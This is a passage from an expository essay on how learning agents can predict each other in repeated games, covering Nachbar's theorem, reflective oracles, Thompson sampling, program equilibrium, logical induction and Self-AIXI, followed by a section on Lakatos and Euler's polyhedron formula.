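The proof depends on a strategy that Nachbar calls an evil twin. In Matching Pennies it goes as follows:

1. Take any deterministic strategy s in Matcher's class. By caution and symmetry, Mismatcher's class contains the strategy that does the same calculation as s and plays the opposite side. This is the evil twin of s.
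2. If Matcher plays s against its evil twin, Matcher loses every round.
3. By learnability, Matcher's forecasts come to reflect this. Matcher then expects almost nothing from continuing with s, although a fair coin would win half the rounds. These histories have positive probability under Matcher's beliefs, so s is not a best response to them.
4. Since s could be any deterministic strategy in the class, none of them is a best response, or even an ε-best response when ε is small.
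5. Now take a strategy σ that randomises. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which σ gives probability above ξ. If σ is within ε of the best, this counterpart is within ε/((1 − δ)ξ) of it, where δ is the discount factor. But no deterministic strategy in the class comes close to the best, so neither does σ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, flipping a coin forever is worth 5 to Matcher, and losing forever is worth 0. If ξ is 0.3, the last step implies that for every strategy in the class, there is a history that Matcher considers possible after which the strategy falls short of the best by at least 5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15.

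The 1997 theorem assumes that players optimise exactly, which makes the last step of its proof simpler, because any deterministic strategy in the support of a best response is itself a best response. The theorem left open whether players who both randomise and make small mistakes could satisfy all the conditions, and the 2005 theorem shows that they cannot.

Enlarging the class does not reconcile learnability with consistency while caution, symmetry and purity hold. If the class contains every strategy that remembers the last ten rounds, the best response to beliefs over that class needs more memory. Adding strategies with more memory makes the best response more complicated again. Consistency returns only when the class is so large that no belief can learn all of it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, instead weakens learnability, requiring only that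 players can learn to predict optimal play rather than every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

### The strategy that contradicts the whole list

Wyeth and colleagues check the four conditions for the reflective-oracle class. The class is learnable because its dominant mixture gives every member positive weight. It is cautious and symmetric because any program that modifies a member's output in a computable way is also in the class. It is consistent because it contains best responses. So purity must fail, and they describe a strategy for which it fails.

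Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the list of programs that can call the oracle. In round t, a strategy called the dissenter queries the oracle to find out whether Tₜ, given the history so far, plays heads with probability above 1/2. It plays tails if the answer is 1 and heads if the answer is 0. If Tₜ plays heads with probability 0.7, the dissenter is certain to play tails. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the dissenter's move random too. Each move takes one oracle call, so the dissenter always halts and belongs to the class.

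Every deterministic strategy in the class appears at some place k on the list, and in round k the dissenter is certain to play the opposite of whatever that strategy plays. Every such strategy therefore takes at least one action that the dissenter has no chance of taking, so the dissenter has no deterministic counterpart. This violates the purity condition of the 2005 theorem and the weaker 1997 condition, which had no fixed ξ and required only that the counterpart's actions have positive probability.

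The dissenter is also on the list. In the round whose number matches its position, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, like the liar program, so it must play heads with probability 1/2. Infinitely many programs on the list produce the dissenter's strategy, so it randomises in infinitely many rounds.

Without the oracle, the same programs satisfy purity. If a randomising program always halts, a deterministic calculation can estimate its probability of heads to within 0.1. A deterministic program can then play heads if the estimate is at least 1/2 and tails otherwise, so its action always has probability at least 0.4 under the original strategy. With a reflective oracle, the estimate comes from a binary search that may receive random answers. If the true probability is exactly 1/2, one run may return 0.49 and another 0.51, so the program that relies on the estimate randomises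 too. This is why Nachbar's theorem applies to ordinary programs with coin flips but not to programs with a reflective oracle. The 1997 paper treated ordinary programs with coin flips separately, and showed by a computability argument that this class is inconsistent when players are very impatient.

The first four steps of Nachbar's proof still apply to the reflective-oracle class. A deterministic member has an evil twin in the class, and the dominant mixture learns to predict the twin. So in Matching Pennies no deterministic member is a best response to the dominant mixture. The best responses in the class randomise, and an evil twin cannot exploit them because it cannot predict the oracle's random answers. The class therefore does not contradict the theorem.

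### Payoffs that never tie

The best responses in the class randomise only at exact ties. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young argue that exact ties should almost never occur. Their example replaces the dollar in Matching Pennies with four prizes. Mismatcher buys Matcher an ice cream cone if both choose heads and a milkshake if both choose tails. Matcher buys Mismatcher a coke if Matcher chooses heads and Mismatcher tails, and a bag of chips if the choices are reversed. The players know their own tastes but not each other's.

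Suppose that after ten rounds Mismatcher forecasts that Matcher will play heads with probability 0.127. Mismatcher will randomise only if both its actions have exactly the same expected utility:

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

So the difference in utility between drinking the coke and buying the cone must be exactly 873/127 (about 6.87) times the difference between eating the chips and buying the shake. Nothing forces Mismatcher's tastes to satisfy this equation. Its forecast depends only on its prior beliefs and the history, and there are finitely many histories of ten rounds. So only finitely many ratios would produce a tie in the eleventh round, and only countably many would ever produce one. If a random draw from a continuous range fixes the tastes before play begins, the probability of hitting one of these ratios is zero.

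Without ties, each player always chooses a definite side. If both forecasts were accurate, one player would have a reason to switch, so at least one forecast is badly wrong in every round.

This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young credit its central step to James Jordan. Their own theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. Each payoff equals a known benchmark plus a random amount drawn from a continuous density on a small interval. All players know the density, but each knows only the draws for its own payoffs. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its next-round forecasts goes to zero. Foster and Young show that in some games, with probability one, some player never learns to predict and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium, whatever the players' prior beliefs and however they learn from the history.

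Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class cannot include payoffs with arbitrary real values, because it is countable and each member has positive prior weight. They also argue that the oracle can influence the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, because it chooses the completion of every program that may not halt. For example, suppose programs that never halt have a total weight of 0.1 and the others contribute 0.45 to the probability of heads and 0.45 to the probability of tails. Depending on the completion, the forecast for heads can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, including exactly 1/2.

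Countability excludes Foster and Young's assumption of continuously drawn payoffs but does not refute their argument. For any one oracle, programs can compute only countably many payoffs, and a continuous draw misses all of them with probability one, so the convergence theorem for the reflective-oracle class covers almost none of the resulting games. The oracle's influence on the mixture does not help with these games either. Once the oracle is fixed, the dominant mixture gives a single forecast for each history, so there are only countably many forecasts, and Foster and Young's reasoning about ties still applies.

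One could instead choose the oracle after the payoffs are drawn. For any given payoffs, some reflective oracle lets programs with access to it compute them, which puts the best responses back in the class. But that oracle contains information about payoffs that were supposed to be private. Foster and Young require that a player's forecast not depend on the actual draws, because the player does not know its opponent's payoffs.

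The replies do work for payoffs of finite precision. Suppose each player's payoffs add n binary digits to its program, and the prior halves a program's weight for each extra digit. By the dominance argument, a player's total expected forecasting error is at most about (n + c) ln 2 nats, where the constant c accounts for the rest of the opponent's program. In a game close to even Matching Pennies between players who care only about the current round, at least one player has a forecasting error of about ln 2 nats or more in every round in which the players are not both indifferent between their actions. So there are on average at most about 2(n + c) such rounds. Specifying the payoffs to one part in a billion takes about 30 digits, which adds about 60 rounds to this limit.

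The forecasts can equal so many different tie points because the histories differ. In the uneven version of Matching Pennies described earlier, Mismatcher plays heads a third of the time instead of half. After many rounds, the frequency of heads differs between the two games, so the mixture's forecast can be exactly 1/3 after one kind of history and exactly 1/2 after the other. With continuous payoffs there is always another digit to learn, so the number of rounds without ties no longer has a finite limit.

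Foster and Young's standard of prediction can also be questioned, because a forecast can be right on average over all the opponents a player might face and still be wrong about the one it does face. John Harsanyi used this idea in 1973 to explain mixed equilibria. In his account, each player chooses a definite action based on small private differences in its payoffs, so it seems to everyone else to randomise. Nachbar notes that learning is compatible with this account if players only have to learn how an opponent's behaviour depends on its private payoffs. Foster and Young accept that the best possible beliefs converge to equilibrium in this averaged sense, but they prove that those beliefs remain far from correct for almost every actual opponent.

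### When the players do not know the game

Leike and colleagues give an example in which players do not know their own payoffs. Two players repeat Matching Pennies, but neither knows the rules or that there is another player. Each only chooses heads or tails and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. Matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and Mismatcher always plays heads. Matcher wins two rounds in three, so the average rewards are 2/3 for Matcher and 1/3 for Mismatcher.

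Both players could do better, since Mismatcher would win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, and Matcher would win every round by always playing heads. Yet both may be Bayesian, with priors that give positive weight to every environment in the reflective-oracle class. Neither ever changes its behaviour because their priors are dogmatic, meaning that each gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular strategy leads to a reward of 0 forever.

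For example, suppose Mismatcher considers only two environments. It gives probability 0.1 to the true one, in which the rewards depend on Matcher's actual cycle, and 0.9 to one that gives the same rewards as long as Mismatcher plays heads but none once it plays tails. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled so that winning every round is worth 1, continuing to play heads is always worth at least 0.30. Playing tails even once is worth at most 0.1, because Mismatcher gives probability 0.9 to receiving nothing from then on, so it plays heads.

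Both hypotheses give the same probability to every reward that Mismatcher receives while it plays heads, so Bayes's rule leaves their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Mismatcher's forecasts of its own rewards are always accurate, and its prior contains a grain of truth. Matcher is in the same position if its prior includes the threat of zero reward for leaving its cycle.

In a known game, play comes to resemble an equilibrium even if a player wrongly fears punishment. In this unknown game it does not, since Mismatcher wins a third of the rounds but could win half by flipping a coin. Leike and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the prior, no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian players in unknown games.

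### Thompson sampling

Their solution is to change the players. A strategy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, the expected difference between the best achievable value and the strategy's own value goes to zero as the game goes on. Bayesian players can fail this test because they avoid experiments that they consider too dangerous. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, passes it by acting on one hypothesis at a time:

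1. The player starts with a prior over all environments that a program with the oracle can generate. Each environment combines a game with whatever other players it contains.
2. It updates the prior by Bayes's rule on the rewards and observations received so far.
3. It draws one environment at random, with the posterior probabilities.
4. It follows an optimal strategy for that environment, as if it were certain of it, for a number of rounds called the effective horizon.
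5. It then returns to step 2 and draws again.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which only a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 7 rounds for ε = 0.5, 22 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 44 rounds for ε = 0.01. The player lets ε shrink towards zero, so it tests later hypotheses for longer. If it drew a new hypothesis every round, it might never carry out a plan whose reward comes only at the end.

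If Mismatcher used Thompson sampling in the two-hypothesis example, each draw would have a one in ten chance of selecting the true environment, so selecting it would take ten draws on average. Mismatcher would then play tails and win. The other hypothesis gives that reward probability zero, so a single win would eliminate it. A player who maximised expected utility under the same beliefs would never play tails.

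A player's environment contains other players who may also use Thompson sampling, so the class has to include the sampler. A strategy in the class can depend only on the history, but a sampler has to remember which hypothesis it drew. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by calculating the probability that the sampler drew each hypothesis, given the actions it has taken since the last draw. Suppose Mismatcher has just drawn in a round where Matcher plays heads. Mismatcher then plays tails with probability 0.1, the chance that it drew the true environment. If it plays heads, it must have drawn the threatening hypothesis, so it will keep playing heads until the next draw.

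The prior weights must also sum to one, and a program with the oracle must be able to estimate them. If they sum to less, the draw in step 3 can fail to select anything, and the player gets stuck. Completion solved this problem for the dominant mixture, but here the player needs each environment's weight separately. The oracle could complete those weights one by one, but it is unclear whether the results would sum to one.

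### Convergence in any computable game

With these pieces, Wyeth and colleagues prove the theorem for unknown games in a few steps:

1. The game is computable and every other player's strategy is in the class, so the environment that each player faces is one that a program with the oracle can generate.
2. An earlier theorem about a single player shows that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in any such environment. So each player's expected shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero.
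3. If the expected shortfall is small, a large shortfall is unlikely. For example, if its expected value is 0.001, the probability that it is 0.1 or more is at most 1 per cent.
4. So for every ε above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others' actual strategies goes to 1. There are finitely many players, so the probability that all their strategies are ε-best responses, and therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium, also goes to 1.

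With the limit-computable oracle, the players' strategies are also limit-computable. The game can be one endless game rather than repetitions of a smaller one, with any finite number of players, hidden information and chance events. The players can begin without knowing that anyone else exists.

In Matching Pennies, suppose the players care only about the current round and play heads with probabilities m and q. Their shortfalls add up to the sum of the distances of m and q from 1/2, so if both shortfalls are below 0.01, both probabilities must be within 0.02 of 1/2. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to these players because it assumes players always optimise against their forecasts, whereas a Thompson sampler acts on a hypothesis it may consider unlikely. But the convergence theorem still requires a game that a program can compute.

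Unlike the result for known games, this one covers the players' strategies as well as their play, because a Thompson sampler that wrongly expects punishment will eventually test that belief. Its convergence guarantee is weaker, though. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gives, with probability one, a round after which play stays close to an equilibrium. Here the probability of a lapse goes to zero over time, but lapses may keep occurring.

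Experiments can also cause permanent losses that asymptotic optimality doesn't measure, because it compares a strategy with the best that the player can still achieve from its current position, however it got there. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a grim trigger that never defects first. It assigns probability 0.99 to this opponent and 0.01 to one who always cooperates. While both players cooperate, the two hypotheses predict the same moves, so the probabilities stay the same. After about 100 draws on average, the sampler draws "always cooperates" and defects, and the real opponent defects from then on. With the payoffs used earlier, the sampler gives up a future worth 30 for one worth 14. Defecting is its best response from the next round on, so it still meets the theorem's optimality criterion. A Bayesian player with the same beliefs would have cooperated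 forever.

### Histories that never occur

The players in this theorem generally do not reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, unlike players who know each other's strategies from the start. Leike and colleagues point out that the theorem's players generally do not learn what would have happened after histories that never occur, so their strategies are generally not ε-best responses after those histories.

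Suppose that the players' first moves lead irreversibly to one of two long games. If they enter the left-hand game, they will eventually play ε-best responses in it. Their strategies also specify what they would do in the right-hand game, but that part depends on their priors because they have no experience of that game. A player may have gone left only because it wrongly expected its opponent to play ruthlessly on the right, and play on the left may never correct this mistake. The theorem doesn't cover the first move either, since it concerns only what happens as the number of rounds grows. Leike and colleagues consider this weaker form of equilibrium unavoidable when the players do not know the environment, because they cannot learn about parts of it that they never interact with.

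## Other ways to let agents predict each other

A reflective oracle stops the regress by answering the hardest questions at random. Some alternatives use ordinary programs and limit what those programs have to predict, while others accept forecasts that are wrong at first and improve with time.

### Programs that read each other's code

There is no regress if neither program runs the other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let the players of a one-shot game submit programs that can read each other's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that threats of this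 kind can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff its opponents could hold it to.

This method hardly involves prediction. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one blank space will defect against each other.

In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benya Fallenstein and three others replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot looks for a proof, in the standard formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if there is none. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other's decision first, but they do cooperate:

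1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If arithmetic proves C, each search finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, so both programs cooperate and C is true.
3. Step 2 is itself a piece of reasoning that arithmetic can carry out. So arithmetic proves that if C is provable, then C is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a theory which proves this about a statement also proves the statement.
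5. So a proof of C exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

The two programs can have different source code, as long as each one searches for such a proof. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. The same paper describes a more careful program that exploits such opponents and still cooperates with FairBot.

Proof search does much worse in Matching Pennies. Suppose Matcher plays heads if it finds a proof that Mismatcher plays heads, and tails otherwise. Mismatcher plays tails if it finds a proof that Matcher plays heads, and heads otherwise. To prove that Mismatcher plays heads, Matcher would have to prove that Mismatcher's search fails. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that some search fails would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic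 cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Matcher therefore finds no proof and plays tails. Mismatcher finds no proof that Matcher plays heads, so it plays heads and wins. Neither program randomises, so Matcher loses every time they play.

FairBot also needs an unlimited search, because it defects only if no proof of any length exists. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, which gives the same kind of cooperation between programs that always halt.

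### Simulations that stop at random

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium*, also from 2019, returns to simulation and adds a way for it to end. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies of this program play each other. The first usually starts a simulation of the second, which usually starts a simulation of the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain contains 20 programs on average and ends with probability one. The other programs copy that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

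Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with a simulated round in place of the previous one. He uses the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. The method only requires running the opponent's code, whereas proof search requires reasoning about it.

It also handles ordinary Matching Pennies quite well. Suppose Matcher copies its simulation of Mismatcher, Mismatcher does the opposite of its simulation of Matcher, and both play heads when they stop early. If m and q are their probabilities of heads, then m = 0.05 + 0.95q and q = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − m). The solution is m ≈ 0.526 and q ≈ 0.501, close to the equilibrium, in which both play heads with probability 0.5.

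But these programs respond to a single sample of the opponent's behaviour, not to its probabilities. In the uneven version, where Matcher gets 1 for matching on heads and 1/2 for matching on tails, the best reply to each side of the coin is the same as before, so the programs still play heads about half the time. At equilibrium, Mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/3. Since Mismatcher plays heads more often than that here, Matcher would do better by always playing heads. A one-call agent with a reflective oracle avoids this mistake because its comparison program accounts for the size of the payoffs.

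### Logical induction

The proof-searching programs rely only on what they can prove. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, instead assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what programs will output. It is an ordinary algorithm, so it needs no oracle.

The algorithm works like a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement it considers, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement proves true. Garrabrant and his colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices were wrong in some simple, persistent way, a trader could exploit the error forever, so such errors must disappear over time.

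Suppose each day n has a program Dₙ that outputs 1 exactly when that day's price for "Dₙ outputs 1" is below 0.5. If the price is 0.3, the program outputs 1 and a buyer gains 0.7. If the price is 0.7, the program outputs 0 and a seller gains 0.7. Some trader could profit without limit if the price kept returning to either value, so the price must approach 0.5 over time.

A trader could still profit if it bought whenever the price was just below 0.5 and sold whenever it was 0.5 or more. The definition excludes such traders by requiring every trade to vary continuously with the price. A trader that switches from buying to selling must therefore trade almost nothing at some price in between, and the market can set its price there. Reflective oracles solve the corresponding problem by randomising at equality.

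The guarantees are about the long run and do not limit how wrong the price can be on a particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The theorems are about beliefs, so an agent that relies on logical induction still needs a rule for choosing actions, and its opponents' choices will depend on that rule.

### Weaker conditions on beliefs

Game theorists have also asked how much players' beliefs have to cover. In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players respond exactly to their forecasts, so a tiny change in a forecast can reverse an action. In Matching Pennies, Matcher always plays heads if it forecasts heads with probability 0.501, and always plays tails if it forecasts heads with probability 0.499. To predict Matcher, Mismatcher has to know whether Matcher's forecast is above or below 0.5.

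This sensitivity disappears if small random shocks affect the payoffs. Suppose that in each round a private shock, drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05, is added to Matcher's gain from playing heads over tails. Matcher then plays heads with probability 0.52 if its forecast is 0.501 and with probability 0.48 if it is 0.499. Mismatcher can be slightly wrong about Matcher's forecast and still be nearly right about its behaviour. A prior therefore only needs to cover strategies close to the ones players use.

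In 2015, Yuichi Noguchi constructed, for any ε above zero, a single set of priors that leads players to an ε-Nash equilibrium in every repeated game with slightly perturbed payoffs, perfect monitoring and discounting. His construction uses no oracle. The payoff perturbations remove the exact ties that the reflective oracle has to settle.

In Thomas Norman's 2022 paper on Bayesian learning, players still optimise exactly but only need to learn to predict optimal play. For example, if a game has an action that always gives a lower payoff than every other, players can leave strategies that use it out of their beliefs. This suits players who assume their opponents optimise, whereas the reflective-oracle class also includes opponents who play badly.

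### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI plans by working out its best action at every future turn. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter and others introduced in 2023, replaces most of this planning with prediction of its own behaviour. It has one mixture over environments and another over strategies that it might be following. For each action, it estimates the expected payoff of taking that action now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

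The mixture over strategies learns from these choices. Once it predicts that the agent will look one step ahead in future, the agent's current one-step lookahead builds on that prediction, so the agent in effect looks two steps ahead. As this repeats, the agent should look further ahead until it acts like AIXI.

The argument works only if the mixture learns to predict the agent, so the agent's beliefs need a grain of truth about the agent itself. Catt et al. assumed this without constructing a class of strategies for which it holds. Wyeth et al. supplied one using the reflective-oracle class. Both mixtures can be computed with the oracle, so the agent's own strategy is in the class for the same reason that best responses are.

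That repair does not guarantee that the agent will plan well. Suppose an agent repeats a two-round task. Button A gives a reward of 0.3 in either round. Button B gives nothing in the first round, but gives a reward of 1 in the second if the agent pressed B in both. If the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and ignores later tasks, pressing B twice is worth 0.9 and pressing A twice is worth 0.57.

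An agent that had already pressed B once would certainly press it again, but suppose its mixture over strategies gives this a probability of only 0.3. The agent then values a first press of B at 0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46, so it presses A instead. It never reaches the situation that would correct its prediction, so the prediction can stay wrong.

Catt and his co-authors ruled out such cases by assuming, roughly, that the agent's predictions of its own future are not much worse after actions it doesn't take. They conjectured that this would hold for all reasonable classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by a team at Google in November 2025, disproves the conjecture. For some ways of measuring the simplicity of programs, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to a best response, even though its beliefs have a grain of truth. The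 same is true of any agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead, whichever oracle it has. The problem goes away if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI treats its own strategy and its environment as unrelated. The Google team combine the two in one hypothesis, called a universe. A universe is a program that generates the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent has a prior over universes and updates it on both its own actions and its observations.

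Doing this with ordinary programs brings back the problem that an agent's hypotheses don't cover the agent itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent that uses a mixture of ordinary programs to predict its actions and observations together. In their example, the environment returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives this rule falls to zero, whereas AIXI's usual mixture always gives it at least a fixed positive probability.

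No program can compute these sequences, but Wyeth and Hutter cannot rule out that the agent would choose one, because its planning is harder to compute than any program in its mixture. They also prove that the mixture does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The Google team instead use an oracle, so that their hypotheses include universes containing such agents.

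The combined model also makes the agent use evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. For each action it considers, the agent predicts what it would observe if it learned that it had taken that action, whereas the one-call agent considers only what its action causes.

The team's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Each agent gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other player's strategy was drawn independently from the same prior. Whatever the other player does, defecting gains the agent 1. Cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by the current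 probability of the copy hypothesis, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. So the agent cooperates once the probability of the copy hypothesis exceeds 1/2.

Let α be 0.2, and suppose that a strategy drawn from the prior matches a run of one, two or three mutual defections with probability 0.55, 0.325 or 0.2125 respectively. Both agents defect in the first three rounds. Only one strategy has to fit this history if the players are copies, but two do if they are independent, so each round raises the probability that they are copies, from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.43 and then 0.54. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

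If the prior instead gave 0.3 to strategies that defect as long as the other player does, the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45, and both agents would defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on α. The Google team argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes α large, because a universe with two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They also prove that priors based on program length always link an agent's strategy to its environment to some degree, whichever universal machine defines the lengths.

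Earlier work on cooperation between similar programs mostly assumed that players can read each other's code, whereas these agents infer their similarity from play. In known repeated games, the Google team prove that the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to beliefs that are nearly correct about what actually happens. The two cooperating agents never defect again, so they never test their belief that a defection would be mutual.

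Evidence from an agent's own actions can also strengthen the dogmatic beliefs described earlier, because the agent may believe that choosing a new action would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low payoffs. For any deterministic strategy, some such beliefs make the agent stick to it.

### The reflective universal inductor

The Google team show that agents of this kind can have a grain of truth with an ordinary reflective oracle. They also construct the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about one weighted mixture of all the programs that can call it, instead of about particular programs. Each program's calls are limited. Given a history h, a symbol b and a probability p, the oracle reports whether the mixture gives b a probability above p as the next symbol after h. As before, it may randomise if the probability is exactly p. The team prove that such an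 oracle exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one.

For example, suppose the mixture contains only two programs. One has weight 0.8 and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The other, a liar L, has weight 0.2. L queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. In the first round, the mixture gives 1 a probability of at least 0.56 whatever L does, so the oracle answers yes with certainty and L outputs 0. No paradox arises, because the query is about the mixture and L has too little weight in it to change the answer.

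If L is the program generating the data, the first 0 raises L's weight from 0.2 to 5/11, or about 0.45. In the second round, the mixture would give 1 a probability of 0.38 if L were certain to output 0, and 0.84 if L were certain to output 1. But L would have to output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither is possible. The mixture must therefore give 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, so L outputs 1 with probability 0.26 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.74.

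The two devices also differ on programs that never halt. Suppose a fair coin has weight 0.5 and a program that runs forever without output has weight 0.25. The inductor's forecast for the first symbol is 1/3 heads, 1/3 tails and 1/3 nothing. Once a symbol appears, the silent program drops out and the forecast becomes 1/2 for each side. A reflective oracle would instead assign the silent program an output. If that output were always heads, the forecast for heads would start at 2/3. The Google team count the influence of this arbitrary choice as a conceptual drawback, though they note that it doesn't stop the forecasts from converging or remove the bound on total error in computable environments.

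One drawback of the inductor is that all agents using it must have the same prior, whereas agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle. The existence proof also requires a program to set a limit on its oracle calls before each symbol, without using the oracle to choose that limit. This allows a binary search to a chosen precision, but not exact planning over an infinite future. The agents therefore look ahead a finite number of rounds and accept small errors. If the number of rounds grows without bound and the errors shrink to zero, the agents still converge to a subjective equilibrium, with a small allowance for imperfect responses.

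Both devices require all agents to use the same oracle, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names prediction without this "precomputed consistency" as an open problem. The constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Agents it admits | Idealisation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | All programs that can call the oracle | One shared oracle, which no program can compute exactly | The class contains its own best responses, and play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in known repeated games |
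| Comparing program texts | Programs that can read each other | Full access to code | Exact copies can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Proof search | Programs whose behaviour arithmetic can describe | Full access to code and unlimited search, though a bounded version exists | Programs with different texts can cooperate, but Matching Pennies has a fixed loser |
| Simulation with random stopping | Programs that can run each other | Full access to code | Simulations end and copies cooperate, but the programs need not play best responses |
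| Logical induction | Any program, as the subject of forecasts | Guarantees only in the long run | No efficient trader can exploit the forecasts without limit |
| Perturbed payoffs | Players who respond optimally to slightly random payoffs | Suitable priors and perfect monitoring | One set of priors leads to an ε-Nash equilibrium in every such repeated game |
| Learning only optimal play | Players who optimise | Beliefs may fail on strategies that are not optimal | Learning is compatible with optimal play in many games that Nachbar's theorem covers |
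| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | A one-step planner with a model of itself | An oracle, as above | The agent's beliefs cover its own strategy, but its planning can stay poor |
| Reflective universal inductor | Programs with limited oracle calls | One shared oracle and one shared prior | Agents converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which copies can cooperate |

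## Lakatos on changing a definition in answer to a counterexample

Each of the constructions above escapes the regress by restricting the agents or by changing what counts as a correct prediction. Mathematicians face a similar choice when they find a counterexample to a claim they thought they had proved. They can give up the claim, restrict it, or change the definitions of its terms. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied these responses in a four-part dialogue that began with *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963). In it, a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters argue about a single formula for solid shapes, while the footnotes give the real history. The pupils change sides as they argue, and the Teacher usually judges each method.

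### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. Let V, E and F be the numbers of its vertices (corners), edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base has 5, 8 and 5, which also gives 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750, and the pupils start from the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra.

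The Teacher offers a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. For the cube it goes like this:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so V − E + F is now 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays at 1. The cube's network now has 17 edges and 10 triangles.
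3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total stays the same in both cases.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face gives 2.

The proof relies on three assumptions, or lemmas: that any polyhedron with a face removed can be stretched flat, that each diagonal creates a new face, and that triangles come away in only these two ways. In the Teacher's view, a proof splits the conjecture into lemmas, which gives critics more to test, but it does not guarantee that the conjecture is true.

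The lemma about removing triangles fails even for the cube. If we take a triangle out of the middle of the network, a face disappears but no edge or vertex does. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so Lakatos calls it a local counterexample, which refutes a lemma, as opposed to a global counterexample, which refutes the conjecture. The Teacher repairs the lemma by allowing only triangles on the boundary to be removed. A pupil then finds an order of removal that leaves two separate triangles, for which V − E + F is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 instead of 1. The Teacher then claims only that some order works.

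### Shapes that break the formula

The pupils then find shapes that refute the conjecture:

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
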